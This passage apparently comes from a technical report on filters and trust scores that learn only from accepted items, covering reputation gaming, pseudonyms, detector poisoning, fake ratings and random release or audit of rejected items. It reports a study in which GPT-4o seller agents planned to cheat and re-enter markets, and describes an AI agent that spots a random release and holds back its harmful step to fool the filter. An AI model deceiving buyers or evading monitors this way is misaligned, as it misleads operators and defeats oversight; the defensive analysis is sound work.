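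Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor while tracing a problem. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent and reports that the malicious code was hidden in binary test files.

The case shows that someone may do useful work for years to gain access if the target is valuable enough. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that a trust score would have done worse than the people who granted the access. A score based on outcomes would probably have been high too, and it would have summarized the past contributions accurately. Those contributions were a poor guide to what Jia Tan would do as a maintainer, because a maintainer could do far more damage and nobody could observe how Jia Tan would use a maintainer's rights before Jia Tan had them.

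### Starting again under a new name

In the first row of the table, a source that has used up its credit needs nine good items to return to 0.9, or eight if it starts again under a new name. With severity weighting, it needs 90 under its old name but still only eight under a new one, so the ability to rename freely cancels almost all of the extra penalty.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) analyses this problem with a repeated game that pairs participants at random in each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. A participant who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. After each period, a share α of the participants leaves and newcomers replace them.

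If names were permanent, participants could welcome every newcomer and punish only those who had cheated, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When renaming is free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and be welcomed again. Newcomers must therefore be worse off than established participants, by enough to make cheating and starting again unprofitable. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". In their version, newcomers cooperate while veterans cheat them part of the time.

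They prove that no stable convention does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. The best average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the participants leave each period, it is about 0.95. Over a whole stay, each participant loses about half of what one period of cooperation is worth.

That loss is modest, but a gatekeeper that distrusts newcomers can lock them out permanently. In the game, a mistreated newcomer still takes part and earns a record, but a newcomer whose items the gatekeeper rejects without a check never earns the record it needs to be trusted. There are other ways to disadvantage newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. A bug-report filter could put newcomers at the back of the queue or pay them later,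 which would still discourage renaming as long as someone eventually checks their reports.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy abusers would keep out some poorer honest participants. Friedman and Resnick prefer to limit each person to one pseudonym per community, issued by an intermediary that cannot link it to the person. Since one person can run thousands of AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to whoever controls the agents.

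Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study AI agents whose reputation determines how much business they receive. In simplified form, honesty pays if

gain from cheating once ≤ future income lost by starting again + direct cost of starting again.

A better reputation increases both what an agent can gain by cheating and what it can lose, because it puts more of the customers' money within the agent's reach and brings in more future income. Which is larger depends partly on how long a record takes to rebuild. A trust threshold of 0.9 treats a source with eight good items and no bad ones the same as a source with 98, so the longer record has no extra value to lose. Requiring a longer record as well would fix this, but newcomers would have to supply more good items before being trusted.

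*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o, now an old model, played all the buyers and sellers. A seller could earn $4 on an honest high-quality product, or $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In probes of their intentions, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63 percent intended to shed a bad reputation by re-entering the market. Human sellers may behave similarly. The paper cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback on sellers rose by 44 percent before they left. Requiring a deposit makes cheating more expensive.

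In a simulated market with ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales involved a false description. The figure fell to 14 of 462 when sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. With a deposit at stake, cheating earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims. Because the payoffs made cheating the most profitable choice under ratings alone, the simulation is better evidence of how sellers respond to incentives than of how often deployed agents cheat.

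The deposit works because the buyer can inspect the product and prove the claim false. If a gatekeeper's own rejection were enough to forfeit a deposit, a source that was wrongly rejected would lose money as well as reputation.

### Shifting what the filter treats as normal

Some attackers try to change what the filter accepts from everyone. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector that represents each item as a point in space. It accepts items within a fixed radius of a centre, which is the average of past items, and then updates the centre with the items it accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept an item outside the radius sends acceptable items that pull the centre towards that item.

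First suppose that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the detector starts with n items and remembers everything, i further items can move the centre by at most

ln(1 + i/n) radii.

Moving the detector's centre by one radius takes about 1.7n items, and moving it by five takes about 147n. If the detector keeps a memory of fixed size n, the centre can move i/n radii after i items, so five radii take only 5n items. Forgetting therefore helps the attacker here, although it made credit-building harder in the earlier table.

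The result is very different if the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic. Measure distances in radii, and let D be how far the centre has moved. An attack item pushes the centre outward by at most 1/n, while an ordinary item pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν) radii,

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with half the traffic can move it by a full radius.

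This bound assumes that the detector continues to accept all ordinary items. If the centre moves far enough for it to reject some of them, the pull back toward normal weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of ordinary items rejected exceeds a limit a, the operator restores a safe version and stops the updates. The expected shift then stays below

(ν + a(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − a)).

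With ν at 10 percent and a at 0.5 percent, this is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 for the simpler bound.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on real web requests and 20 types of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2 percent, a simulated attacker failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16.

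Supplying 15 percent of the items may be impractical for an attacker on a busy website. But if a small software project receives 30 reports a month from everyone else, an attacker needs to send only five or six to reach about 15 percent. The safeguard also requires the operator to know how many ordinary items the filter rejects. Kloft and Laskov could measure this on requests they knew to be harmless, but a gatekeeper that learns only from accepted items doesn't have this figure.

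The exact bounds apply only to this simple detector, but a judge that stores its own rulings as precedents faces a similar risk. Elastic's bug-report system avoids that risk for now by not feeding outcomes back into its rules.

### Sources that adjust their items to the rule

In *Strategic Apple Tasting*, Harris and two colleagues model one-sided feedback when applicants try to look better than they are. T applicants arrive one at a time, each described by d attributes. The operator announces a rule that adds up the weighted attributes and accepts totals above a cut-off. Each applicant can change their attributes by up to a distance δ, and makes the smallest change that gets them accepted. The change doesn't affect the applicant's real quality, which the operator learns only if it accepts them.

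Altered applications harm learning more than noisy ones do. If a constant fraction of applicants alter their attributes, the standard estimate stays wrong no matter how much data the operator collects.

The proposed method raises the cut-off by as much as an applicant could gain from altering an application. Applicants who score well above the raised cut-off had no reason to alter anything, so the operator learns only from their cases. The method disadvantages good applicants who score just below the raised cut-off, because they now have to polish their applications to get in. It would therefore reject an honest newcomer who writes tersely and doesn't know to do this.

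Regret is measured against the best fixed rule when all applicants are truthful. If applicants are varied and arrive at random, regret grows roughly like √T, the same rate as in ordinary apple tasting, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the number of attributes, d. A simpler method accepts everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to cheat, and then fixes the rule. Its regret grows like d·T^(2/3).

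The second method may be the better choice in practice, although its rate looks worse. With ten attributes and δ = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first method's guarantee becomes stronger only after about a billion billion applicants. If an opponent chooses the applicants, the guarantee weakens to T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which is close to T for ten attributes.

Each applicant in this model appears only once, so these guarantees don't cover credit-building. A source that expects to return would have a reason to behave well during the initial period and cheat afterwards.

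### Ratings from rivals and from invented reviewers

Rivals have little opportunity to interfere with a score based only on the gatekeeper's own rulings, unless they can pose as the source. Outside ratings can correct the gatekeeper's mistakes, but they also let rivals lower the score.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how cheap manipulating ratings can be. It studied ERC-8004, a public registry where AI agents receive ratings, on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. Any account except the agent's owner or operator can leave a rating, without proof that it ever dealt with the agent. The median cost of a rating ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055 across the three blockchains.

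The registry's summary function takes a plain average and sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so a single extreme rating can ruin the average of even the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, it would take 171 ratings of zero to bring that agent's average below 90, and these would cost about 46 cents in total at the lowest median price.

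Xiong and colleagues also looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same place. On the three blockchains, 59 to 91 percent of reviewers belonged to such groups. Without their ratings, between 16 and 87 percent of rated agents would have none. Shared funding can be innocent, as when a company sets up accounts for its users, but many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long series of agents.

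The evidence of attacks on rivals is weaker. Among agents rated by both the suspicious groups and other reviewers, the suspicious groups' ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The lower scores could be sabotage, or they could come from automated reviewers that give almost everyone between 70 and 80. Little money was at stake. The payment data covered one blockchain, and the median agent in it had received $0.70. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the manipulation caused any losses.

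They recommend making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) pursues a similar aim by rating a provider through chains of past payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost 20 percent of everything those buyers had spent. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much a client can lose by capping the trust that one agent extends to another, since losses could otherwise be unlimited if payments grow with reputation. Both designs make invented reviewers less useful, but they put honest newcomers with no connection to the network at the same disadvantage.

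### When gaming pays for itself

For some filters, a source that must send 98 good items before it can pass off eleven bad ones still leaves the operator better off. If a good item is worth 1 to the operator and a bad one does h worth of harm, the total is 98 − 11h, which is positive as long as h is below about 8.9. A project that receives 98 reports of real flaws and wastes eleven afternoons on false ones has probably gained. For XZ Utils, however, no realistic number of good patches would have made up for a working backdoor.

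The operator also benefits less if the good items are trivial. An AI agent can produce 98 spelling corrections with almost no effort, and when the trust score learns from the gatekeeper's own verdicts, the corrections only need to look good to the gatekeeper. If the score counted only confirmed, useful work, gaming it would take more effort and the operator would get more value from the work.

The source also chooses which items will be bad, so h should be the worst harm that a light check could let through, not the average harm of a bad item. An operator can limit this harm by using light checks only on items where a source could gain less by cheating than it would lose by starting again. With the plain beta formula and a bar of 0.9, that loss is the work of producing about eight good items, plus any deposit or cost of a new identity. Items with more at stake need a full review, however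 good the source's record is.

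## Releasing or auditing a random share of rejected items

A full review of high-stakes items limits what a cheating source can gain, but it doesn't show how many good items the gatekeeper rejects elsewhere. An operator can estimate this by drawing rejected items at random and either releasing them to see what happens, which risks harm, or having someone check them, which takes labour.

Releasing and auditing a random share of rejected items are both forms of *counterfactual evaluation*, estimating what would have happened under rulings the gatekeeper did not make. An apple-tasting learner accepts doubtful items to improve its later rulings. Here, accepting items at random does that and also measures how good the rulings are.

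### One item standing for twenty

Suppose a filter rejects 1,000 items and the operator releases each with a probability of 5 percent. Fifty get through, and 30 of those prove good. Each item had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so each released item represents 20 rejected ones, and about 600 of the 1,000 were good.

This is the earlier propensity correction for audits, known as *inverse propensity weighting*. For each rejected item, let Y be 1 if the item is good and 0 if it is bad, and let p be its probability of release. Then

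estimated number of good items = sum of Y/p over the released items.

An item adds Y/p to the sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds p × Y/p = Y. On average, the sum therefore equals the true number of good items, even if p varies from item to item.

A single estimate can still be far off. If the draws are independent, each good item adds (1 − p)/p to the variance, which is 19 here. With 600 good items, the variance is 11,400 and the standard error is about 107. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 390 to 810.

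Part of this error arises because the number of releases varies around an average of 50. If chance releases 57 items, the estimate will tend to be 14 percent too high. The operator can remove this part of the error by normalising the weights, which means dividing the weighted number of good items by the total weight of all released items, then multiplying by 1,000. This reduces the standard error to about 68. When p varies, normalising can introduce a slight bias in small samples, but the gain in precision usually outweighs it.

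Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being drawn. If the operator leaves 200 of the 1,000 items out of the draw because their sources have very low scores, the released items provide an estimate only for the other 800. The operator's data would look the same whether the 200 were all good or all bad.

### Adding a model's predictions

An operator usually has some idea which rejected items are good, and a *doubly robust* estimator makes use of it. Let m be a model's predicted probability that an item is good. Then

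estimate = sum of m over all rejected items + sum of (Y − m)/p over the released items.

The first sum is the model's estimate, and the second corrects it. If the model gives every item a probability of 0.5, it predicts 500 good items in all and 25 among the 50 released. The operator finds 30 good items among those released, five more than predicted. Each released item represents 20 rejected items, so the correction is 5 × 20 = 100 and the final estimate is again 600.

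Even this crude model reduces the standard error from 107 to 69, because the random draw now affects only the prediction errors. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) uses a similar trick, measuring rewards from one half instead of zero. A better model, which correctly splits the items into 500 that are good 90 percent of the time and 500 that are good 30 percent of the time, reduces the standard error to about 53.

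The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. When a computer draws items with known probabilities, the propensities are right by design, so a poor model can only make the estimate noisier. But for items the operator never releases, the estimate relies on the model alone.

Weights are less important for training a model than for estimating a total. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models to choose among options from logs that showed only whether the chosen option was right. The system that collected the data picked an option uniformly at random 10 percent of the time and logged the exact probability of every choice. Weighting by those probabilities did not improve the trained model. A model flexible enough to learn the right answer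 for each kind of case can do so even when the training data has the kinds in the wrong proportions, as long as it includes examples of each. Yuan notes that nothing constrains the model's predictions for options that the system never tries.

### From released items to a trust score

A trust score is an average over everything a source sends, so it does need the weights. The earlier source's short reports are good 90 percent of the time and its long ones 60 percent. It sends 80 of each, and the filter accepts only the long ones. The operator releases eight of the rejected reports, or 10 percent, and seven of them are good.

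| What enters the beta formula | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's rulings | 80 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes of the accepted reports | 48 | 32 | 0.60 |
| The same plus the released reports, each counted once | 55 | 33 | 0.62 |
| The same plus the released reports, each counted ten times | 118 | 42 | 0.73 |

The source's true rate is 0.75. Without weights, the random releases hardly change the score, because eight reports have little influence beside 80.

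The last row overstates how much the operator knows, because eight reports carry half the total weight. A standard correction uses the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 160²/880, or about 29 reports. Scaling both counts down to a total of 29 gives a score of 0.72, which new evidence will change about as quickly as it should.

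Newcomers are harder to score. At a release rate of 5 percent, there is a 77 percent chance that none of a newcomer's five rejected reports is released. If one is released and it is good, the unnormalised estimate is 20 good reports, although the source sent only five. The normalised estimate is that 100 percent of the source's rejected reports are good, based on a single report.

An operator can release or check newcomers' rejected items more often. If it samples half of them, the chance of missing all of a newcomer's first three rejections is one in eight, and each sampled item gets a weight of only two in the estimates. The operator can also pool items from many newcomers to test whether the filter is too strict with newcomers as a group, which takes far fewer items per source.

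All this depends on logging each item's propensity, its probability of release, when the draw takes place. Suppose the operator rejects two batches of 500 items and releases 5 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. In the first batch 20 of the 25 released items are good, and in the second 40 of 100 are. Dividing each count of good items by its batch's release rate gives the correct estimate of 20 × 20 + 40 × 5 = 600 good items among the 1,000 rejected. An operator who has lost the two rates and pools the releases will find 60 good items out of 125 and estimate 480.

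### Stripe's released payments

The payment company Stripe has used random release against card fraud, as Manapat explained in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A model scores each payment from 0 to 100 for fraud risk, and Stripe blocks those above a cut-off, say 50. Manapat recounts that when the team retrained the model a year later, in the same way and with the same amount of data, it performed much worse. Fraudsters do adapt, but Manapat attributes the decline mainly to the first model having blocked the payments that the second needed to learn what fraud looks like.

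Stripe's first remedy was to let through 5 percent of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat uses invented figures to show how to estimate the share of fraud the model identifies from this sample. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, the threshold for blocking, and Stripe releases 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent, then about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and 20,000 are legitimate. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50, so the model identifies 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 percent.

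The next version made release less likely as the fraud score rose. Manapat reasoned that a payment scoring 51 is a close call, while one scoring 100 is almost certainly fraud. A small calculation supports the change. Suppose 500 rejected items are borderline and half of them are good, while another 500 look hopeless and 2 percent of them are good. Releasing 5 percent of each group lets out about 37 bad items. If the number of good items is estimated separately for each group and then added up, the total has a standard error of about 51 items. Releasing 8 percent of the borderline items and 2 percent of the hopeless ones still releases 50 items, but only about 30 are bad, and the standard error falls to about 44.

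Very small propensities make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000. Manapat reports that Stripe's accuracy estimates, calculated over the last 90 days, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period. A minimum release rate limits these jumps. It also protects against the filter being badly wrong about the items it rejects with the highest confidence.

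For every payment, Stripe logged the score, the probability of release, the original ruling and the action it took. With this log, a team can test any number of new models or cut-offs without deploying them. For example, it can test a cut-off of 62 by recalculating the weighted totals with 62 instead of 50.

Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, confirms that Stripe used random release to collect training data as well as for measurement. Neither account gives the losses or the number of good payments recovered, so they show that a large company found random release practical, but not how much it gained. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe an eBay system that instead uses risk scores in place of the missing outcomes for blocked payments. It was trained on 3.91 million blocked payments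 and 2.06 million approved ones.

### Loans approved at random

Lending provides the clearest measurements, because one lender, Monedo, approved a random sample of all its applicants, including people it would normally have turned down. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on Monedo's small loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 approved at random.

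In the random sample, 66 percent fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39 percent of the applicants accepted in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, these figures imply that between 16 and 27 percent of rejected applicants would have repaid. Monedo was right to reject most of them, but it could not have made this estimate from accepted loans alone.

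Kozodoi and colleagues also used the sample to test verdict feedback directly. They trained models in ten ways and tested all of them on the randomly approved applicants. A model trained only on accepted applicants ranked a good applicant above a bad one 80 percent of the time. Adding the rejected applicants and labelling them all bad lowered this to 67 percent, the worst of the ten results, although most of those labels were probably correct. The best method, which guessed labels for carefully chosen rejected applicants, reached 82 percent.

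Corrections did badly when each applicant's probability of being accepted was unknown. Kozodoi and colleagues tested how closely each evaluation method predicted a model's performance in the random sample. Estimates of ranking accuracy were off by about 12 percentage points when based on accepted applicants alone, and by 13 when those applicants were reweighted. A doubly robust estimate of the share of bad loans a lender would approve was off by 12 points, compared with under 4 points for the uncorrected estimate.

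These failures aren't evidence against random release, because the researchers had to estimate the weights from Monedo's ordinary decisions. Some kinds of applicant appeared only among the rejected, so no weighting of the accepted applicants could represent them. The doubly robust method also had to be adapted to lending and had to predict losses from 2,409 features. An evaluation that filled in the missing labels from earlier risk scores came within about one point of the true ranking accuracy, but measuring that gap required the random sample.

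### Hiring without random interviews

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, are often closer to the position of an operator with old records and no random releases. They studied 88,666 job applications to a large American company, whose recruiters rejected 95 percent based on the résumé alone. The company only learned how well an applicant would do if it interviewed them.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

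score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

The bonus favours applicants unlike those already in the data, since interviewing them would teach the algorithm more.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

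Over the 16 months of the test, the algorithm that explored would have produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the other algorithm, but still far more than the recruiters did. Neither algorithm affected who got an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates with inverse propensity weights, based on how likely the recruiters were to interview each applicant.

Those propensities come from a model of the recruiters' behaviour, so the estimates rely on the assumption that recruiters did not act on relevant information missing from the data. This is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised fields in the software. Li and colleagues could also check it, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no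 better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no hidden skill at spotting good candidates.

Two other limits matter more for a gatekeeper. First, the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned from those five. Second, hiring is a later decision by the same company, so a prejudice shared by its interviewers would look like a difference in applicants' quality.

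An uncertainty bonus also can't replace a random draw. With the bonus, each applicant's probability of acceptance is either 0 or 1, which provides no weights for estimating how the rejected applicants would have done. An operator who uses one still needs a small random draw to measure false rejections.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service has long run random audits separately from its ordinary enforcement. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that it selected about 15,000 tax returns a year for research audits, at random within groups defined mainly by income and tax credits. It used the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that targets other audits. It did not train the model on those targeted audits, which kept the model from learning from its own choices.

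Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year a selection rule chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received the results a year later, and estimated the average underpayment in the whole population.

Their own method groups tax returns by predicted underpayment, picks a group with a probability that rises with its predicted risk, and then picks a return at random within that group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, inverse propensity weights can correct for the uneven sampling.

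| Selection rule and estimate | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment, model estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| One in ten random, model estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| One in ten random, estimate from those alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
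| Risk-weighted lottery | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Although it selected partly at random, the risk-weighted lottery still found 93 percent of the money that pure targeting found, with almost no bias. The 4.3 percent bias in the fourth row is probably chance, since an estimate from random audits alone is unbiased in theory.

But a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 10 percent for the model estimate when one audit in ten is random, and about 25 percent for the lottery. An operator who needs a single figure from a small sample might reasonably prefer the model estimate. Larger samples reduce the random error but not the bias, so the lottery becomes the better choice as audits accumulate. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a model could reduce the lottery's variance, as a doubly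 robust estimator does.

Insurers that investigate only suspicious claims have a similar problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that they can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and proposes choosing claims to investigate at random, with each claim's probability proportional to its predicted risk.

### How much checking is enough

Random checks take up the time of the staff the filter is supposed to relieve. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, measures this trade-off in a system that automatically approves or blocks a payment only when recent random audits show that such rulings are accurate enough, and leaves all other cases to people. Deng simulated the audits on public datasets in which every outcome is known.

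For online payments, people reviewed 27.0 percent of cases in total when 5 percent were audited. The total fell to 23.2 percent at an audit rate of 10 percent, because the extra evidence justified automating more cases. It then rose to 29.5 percent at a rate of 20 percent and 37.6 percent at 30 percent, as audits made up most of the workload. The best rate differed between datasets, so 10 percent is not a general rule.

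Rejections were harder to justify than approvals. Deng allowed automatic blocking only if at most 5 percent of the blocked payments would be legitimate. In the main tests on both payment datasets, the audits never provided enough evidence of this, so people had to handle every suspicious payment. Only a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions met the standard.

Evidence also goes out of date. In one dataset of card payments, the system had enough evidence for automatic rulings 25.4 percent of the time when outcomes arrived at once, but 2.9 percent when they arrived seven hours late. Deng proves that no amount of past auditing can guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. For the online payments, the limit on fraud among approved payments was 2 percent. Allowing for a possible rise in fraud of 0.05 percentage points a day reduced automation from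 84.4 percent of cases to 5.4 percent.

By the simplest version of Deng's formula, an auditor must check 149 items from a source without finding a bad one to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent are bad. If the threshold is 10 percent, the number falls to 29. Most sources will never have that many audited items, so random audits are better at revealing errors in the filter than at showing that a particular source is reliable.

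### Who pays for the lottery

The operator bears the losses from the bad items it releases. In the example with 1,000 rejected items, it released 20 bad ones. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers defaulted, about 530 more than would have at the usual rate. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for these losses, for example $10,000, and choosing the release probabilities that yield the most information within it.

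Random releases and audits can harm people outside the company. A borrower who gets a loan they can't repay is worse off than if they had been rejected. In the tax simulation, more than half of the random audits found less than $200, and Henderson and colleagues note that audits of honest taxpayers can seem unfair and may reduce later compliance. Random release also lets in one good newcomer by luck while another with the same record stays out, although both would stay out if nothing were released.

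Sources may also try to exploit the draw. At a release rate of 5 percent, someone who submits 20 copies of a bad item has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts also break the assumption that the cases are independent. Manapat addresses this by making one draw for each payment session and allowing or blocking everything in it. A bug-report filter could likewise make one draw for all near-identical reports, though a source with many accounts could vary the wording.

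A source that can recognise a random release might also change how it behaves afterwards. For example, an AI agent that expected a filter to block its action might notice that the action went through and not take the harmful next step. Rejected actions would then look safer than they are. The operator should therefore make the draw in secret after the item arrives, and avoid any label or delay that distinguishes released items from ordinary acceptances. Checking a stored copy of a rejected item avoids this problem, because the source has already submitted the content and sees only an ordinary rejection.

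## Feedback when risky items cannot be released

A filter that stops AI agents from wiping customer databases can't release a random 5 percent of the actions it rejects to find out which were safe. Its operator has to learn about rejected actions in other ways, each of which requires an assumption that random release doesn't.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

When people review agents' actions, some are more lenient than others, so the lenient reviewers' records include outcomes of actions that a stricter colleague would have stopped. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction.

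Suppose two people have each ruled on 100 actions, and a lottery decided who got which:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted and good | Accepted and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Strict | 30 | 70 | 66 | 4 |

To test a new filter, the operator takes the 90 actions that the lenient reviewer accepted, ranks them by the filter's estimate of risk, and removes the 20 riskiest. That leaves 70, as many as the strict reviewer accepted. If the 20 include five of the six bad actions, one bad action remains, compared with four among those the strict reviewer accepted. The operator knows the outcome of every action in this comparison. The filter's result is partly due to the lenient reviewer, who had already removed ten actions.

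The same records show how often the strict reviewer was wrong to reject. The lottery should have given both batches about the same number of good actions. The lenient reviewer's batch had between 84 and 94, depending on how many of the ten rejected actions were good. The strict reviewer accepted only 66 good actions, so between 18 and 28 of that reviewer's 30 rejections were probably mistakes. With batches this small, chance alone could shift either figure by about a dozen.

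Without the lottery, the comparison can fail badly. If a dispatcher had sent routine actions to the lenient reviewer and unusual ones to the strict reviewer, the strict reviewer's batch might have contained only 70 good actions. In that case, only four of the 30 rejections would have been mistakes.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied contraction to New York City judges' decisions about which defendants to release before trial. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. If an algorithm had chosen which of the defendants released by the most lenient judges to jail instead, it could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more.

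New York did not assign cases to judges at random, but within the same courthouse, month and weekday, defendants' average characteristics appeared unrelated to their judge's leniency. The result could still mislead if lenient judges were better at noticing things that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign of this. A model trained on defendants whom lenient judges had released predicted about the right rate of missed court dates among those whom stricter judges had released.

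Contraction can assess only filters stricter than the most lenient reviewer, since nobody knows how that reviewer's rejections would have turned out. Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, considers it a major drawback that the data must include reviewers as lenient as the filter being assessed. An AI filter with a fixed cut-off has only one level of leniency. The operator could randomly assign actions to a strict or a lenient setting, but this would randomly release some of the actions that fall between the two, which the operator wanted to avoid.

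The operator can also use the old records for a simpler test, by running the AI filter on the 84 good actions that the lenient reviewer accepted. Each one the filter rejects is a known false rejection, and no new action has to run. This test finds mistakes only on the kinds of action that someone once allowed.

### Where experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to handle kinds of cases that nearly every expert rejects. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5 percent chance of acceptance, they add it to the training data, treating the rejection as the true outcome. Propensity weighting can then correct for uneven sampling among the remaining cases. The method assumes that experts who consistently agree about a kind of case are usually right.

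De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on reports about 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Staff decide which reports to investigate, and the data include later placements outside the home only for those reports. The added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few reports that staff would almost certainly reject. In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that confident rejections were common and always correct. A model trained only on known outcomes then misjudged many of the rejected cases, and the added labels corrected this. The second test shows that the method works when experts' confident rejections are correct, but it doesn't measure how often they are correct in practice.

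A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulates experts who share a bias. Its version of the method performed best in every simulated case except the one designed to make it fail.

For a gatekeeper, this is verdict feedback limited to unanimous rejections. An AI filter is always consistent with itself, so its consistency is no evidence that its rulings are right. Agreement among several people is stronger evidence, but only if they decided independently. If they all follow a rule that agents may never edit their own settings, they will reject every such edit, including the harmless ones.

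The method may be more useful for finding disagreements. If the experts almost always reject a kind of action, but a model trained on known outcomes predicts that it is safe, either the experts or the model is wrong. An operator with limited staff could check those actions first.

### Worst-case bounds

An operator can find the range of a source's possible rates of good actions without assuming anything about the rejected ones. The low end treats them all as bad, and the high end treats them all as good. Suppose a source submits 50 actions and the filter accepts 30, of which 27 prove good. The source's true rate is then between 27/50 and 47/50, or 54 and 94 percent. The range is as wide as the share of actions rejected, so it is widest for the sources most at risk of lock-out. If the filter had accepted only five of the 50, the range would span 90 percentage points.

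Worst-case assumptions can still support a firm conclusion. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, but they had to guess how defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. When the researchers assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the estimated reduction was still about 14 percent.

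Differences between reviewers can narrow the range, as in the two-reviewer example. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), an exact estimate requires reviewers to use unrecorded information uniformly. Bounds don't require this, and they tighten when reviewers respond differently to the recorded facts.

An operator could apply the bounds to trust scores by restricting a source only if even its best possible rate is too low. This would protect newcomers from unsupported rejections, but it would also protect a bad source whose actions the filter had always rejected. Someone has to look at the rejected actions to tell the two apart.

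### Blind review of stored actions

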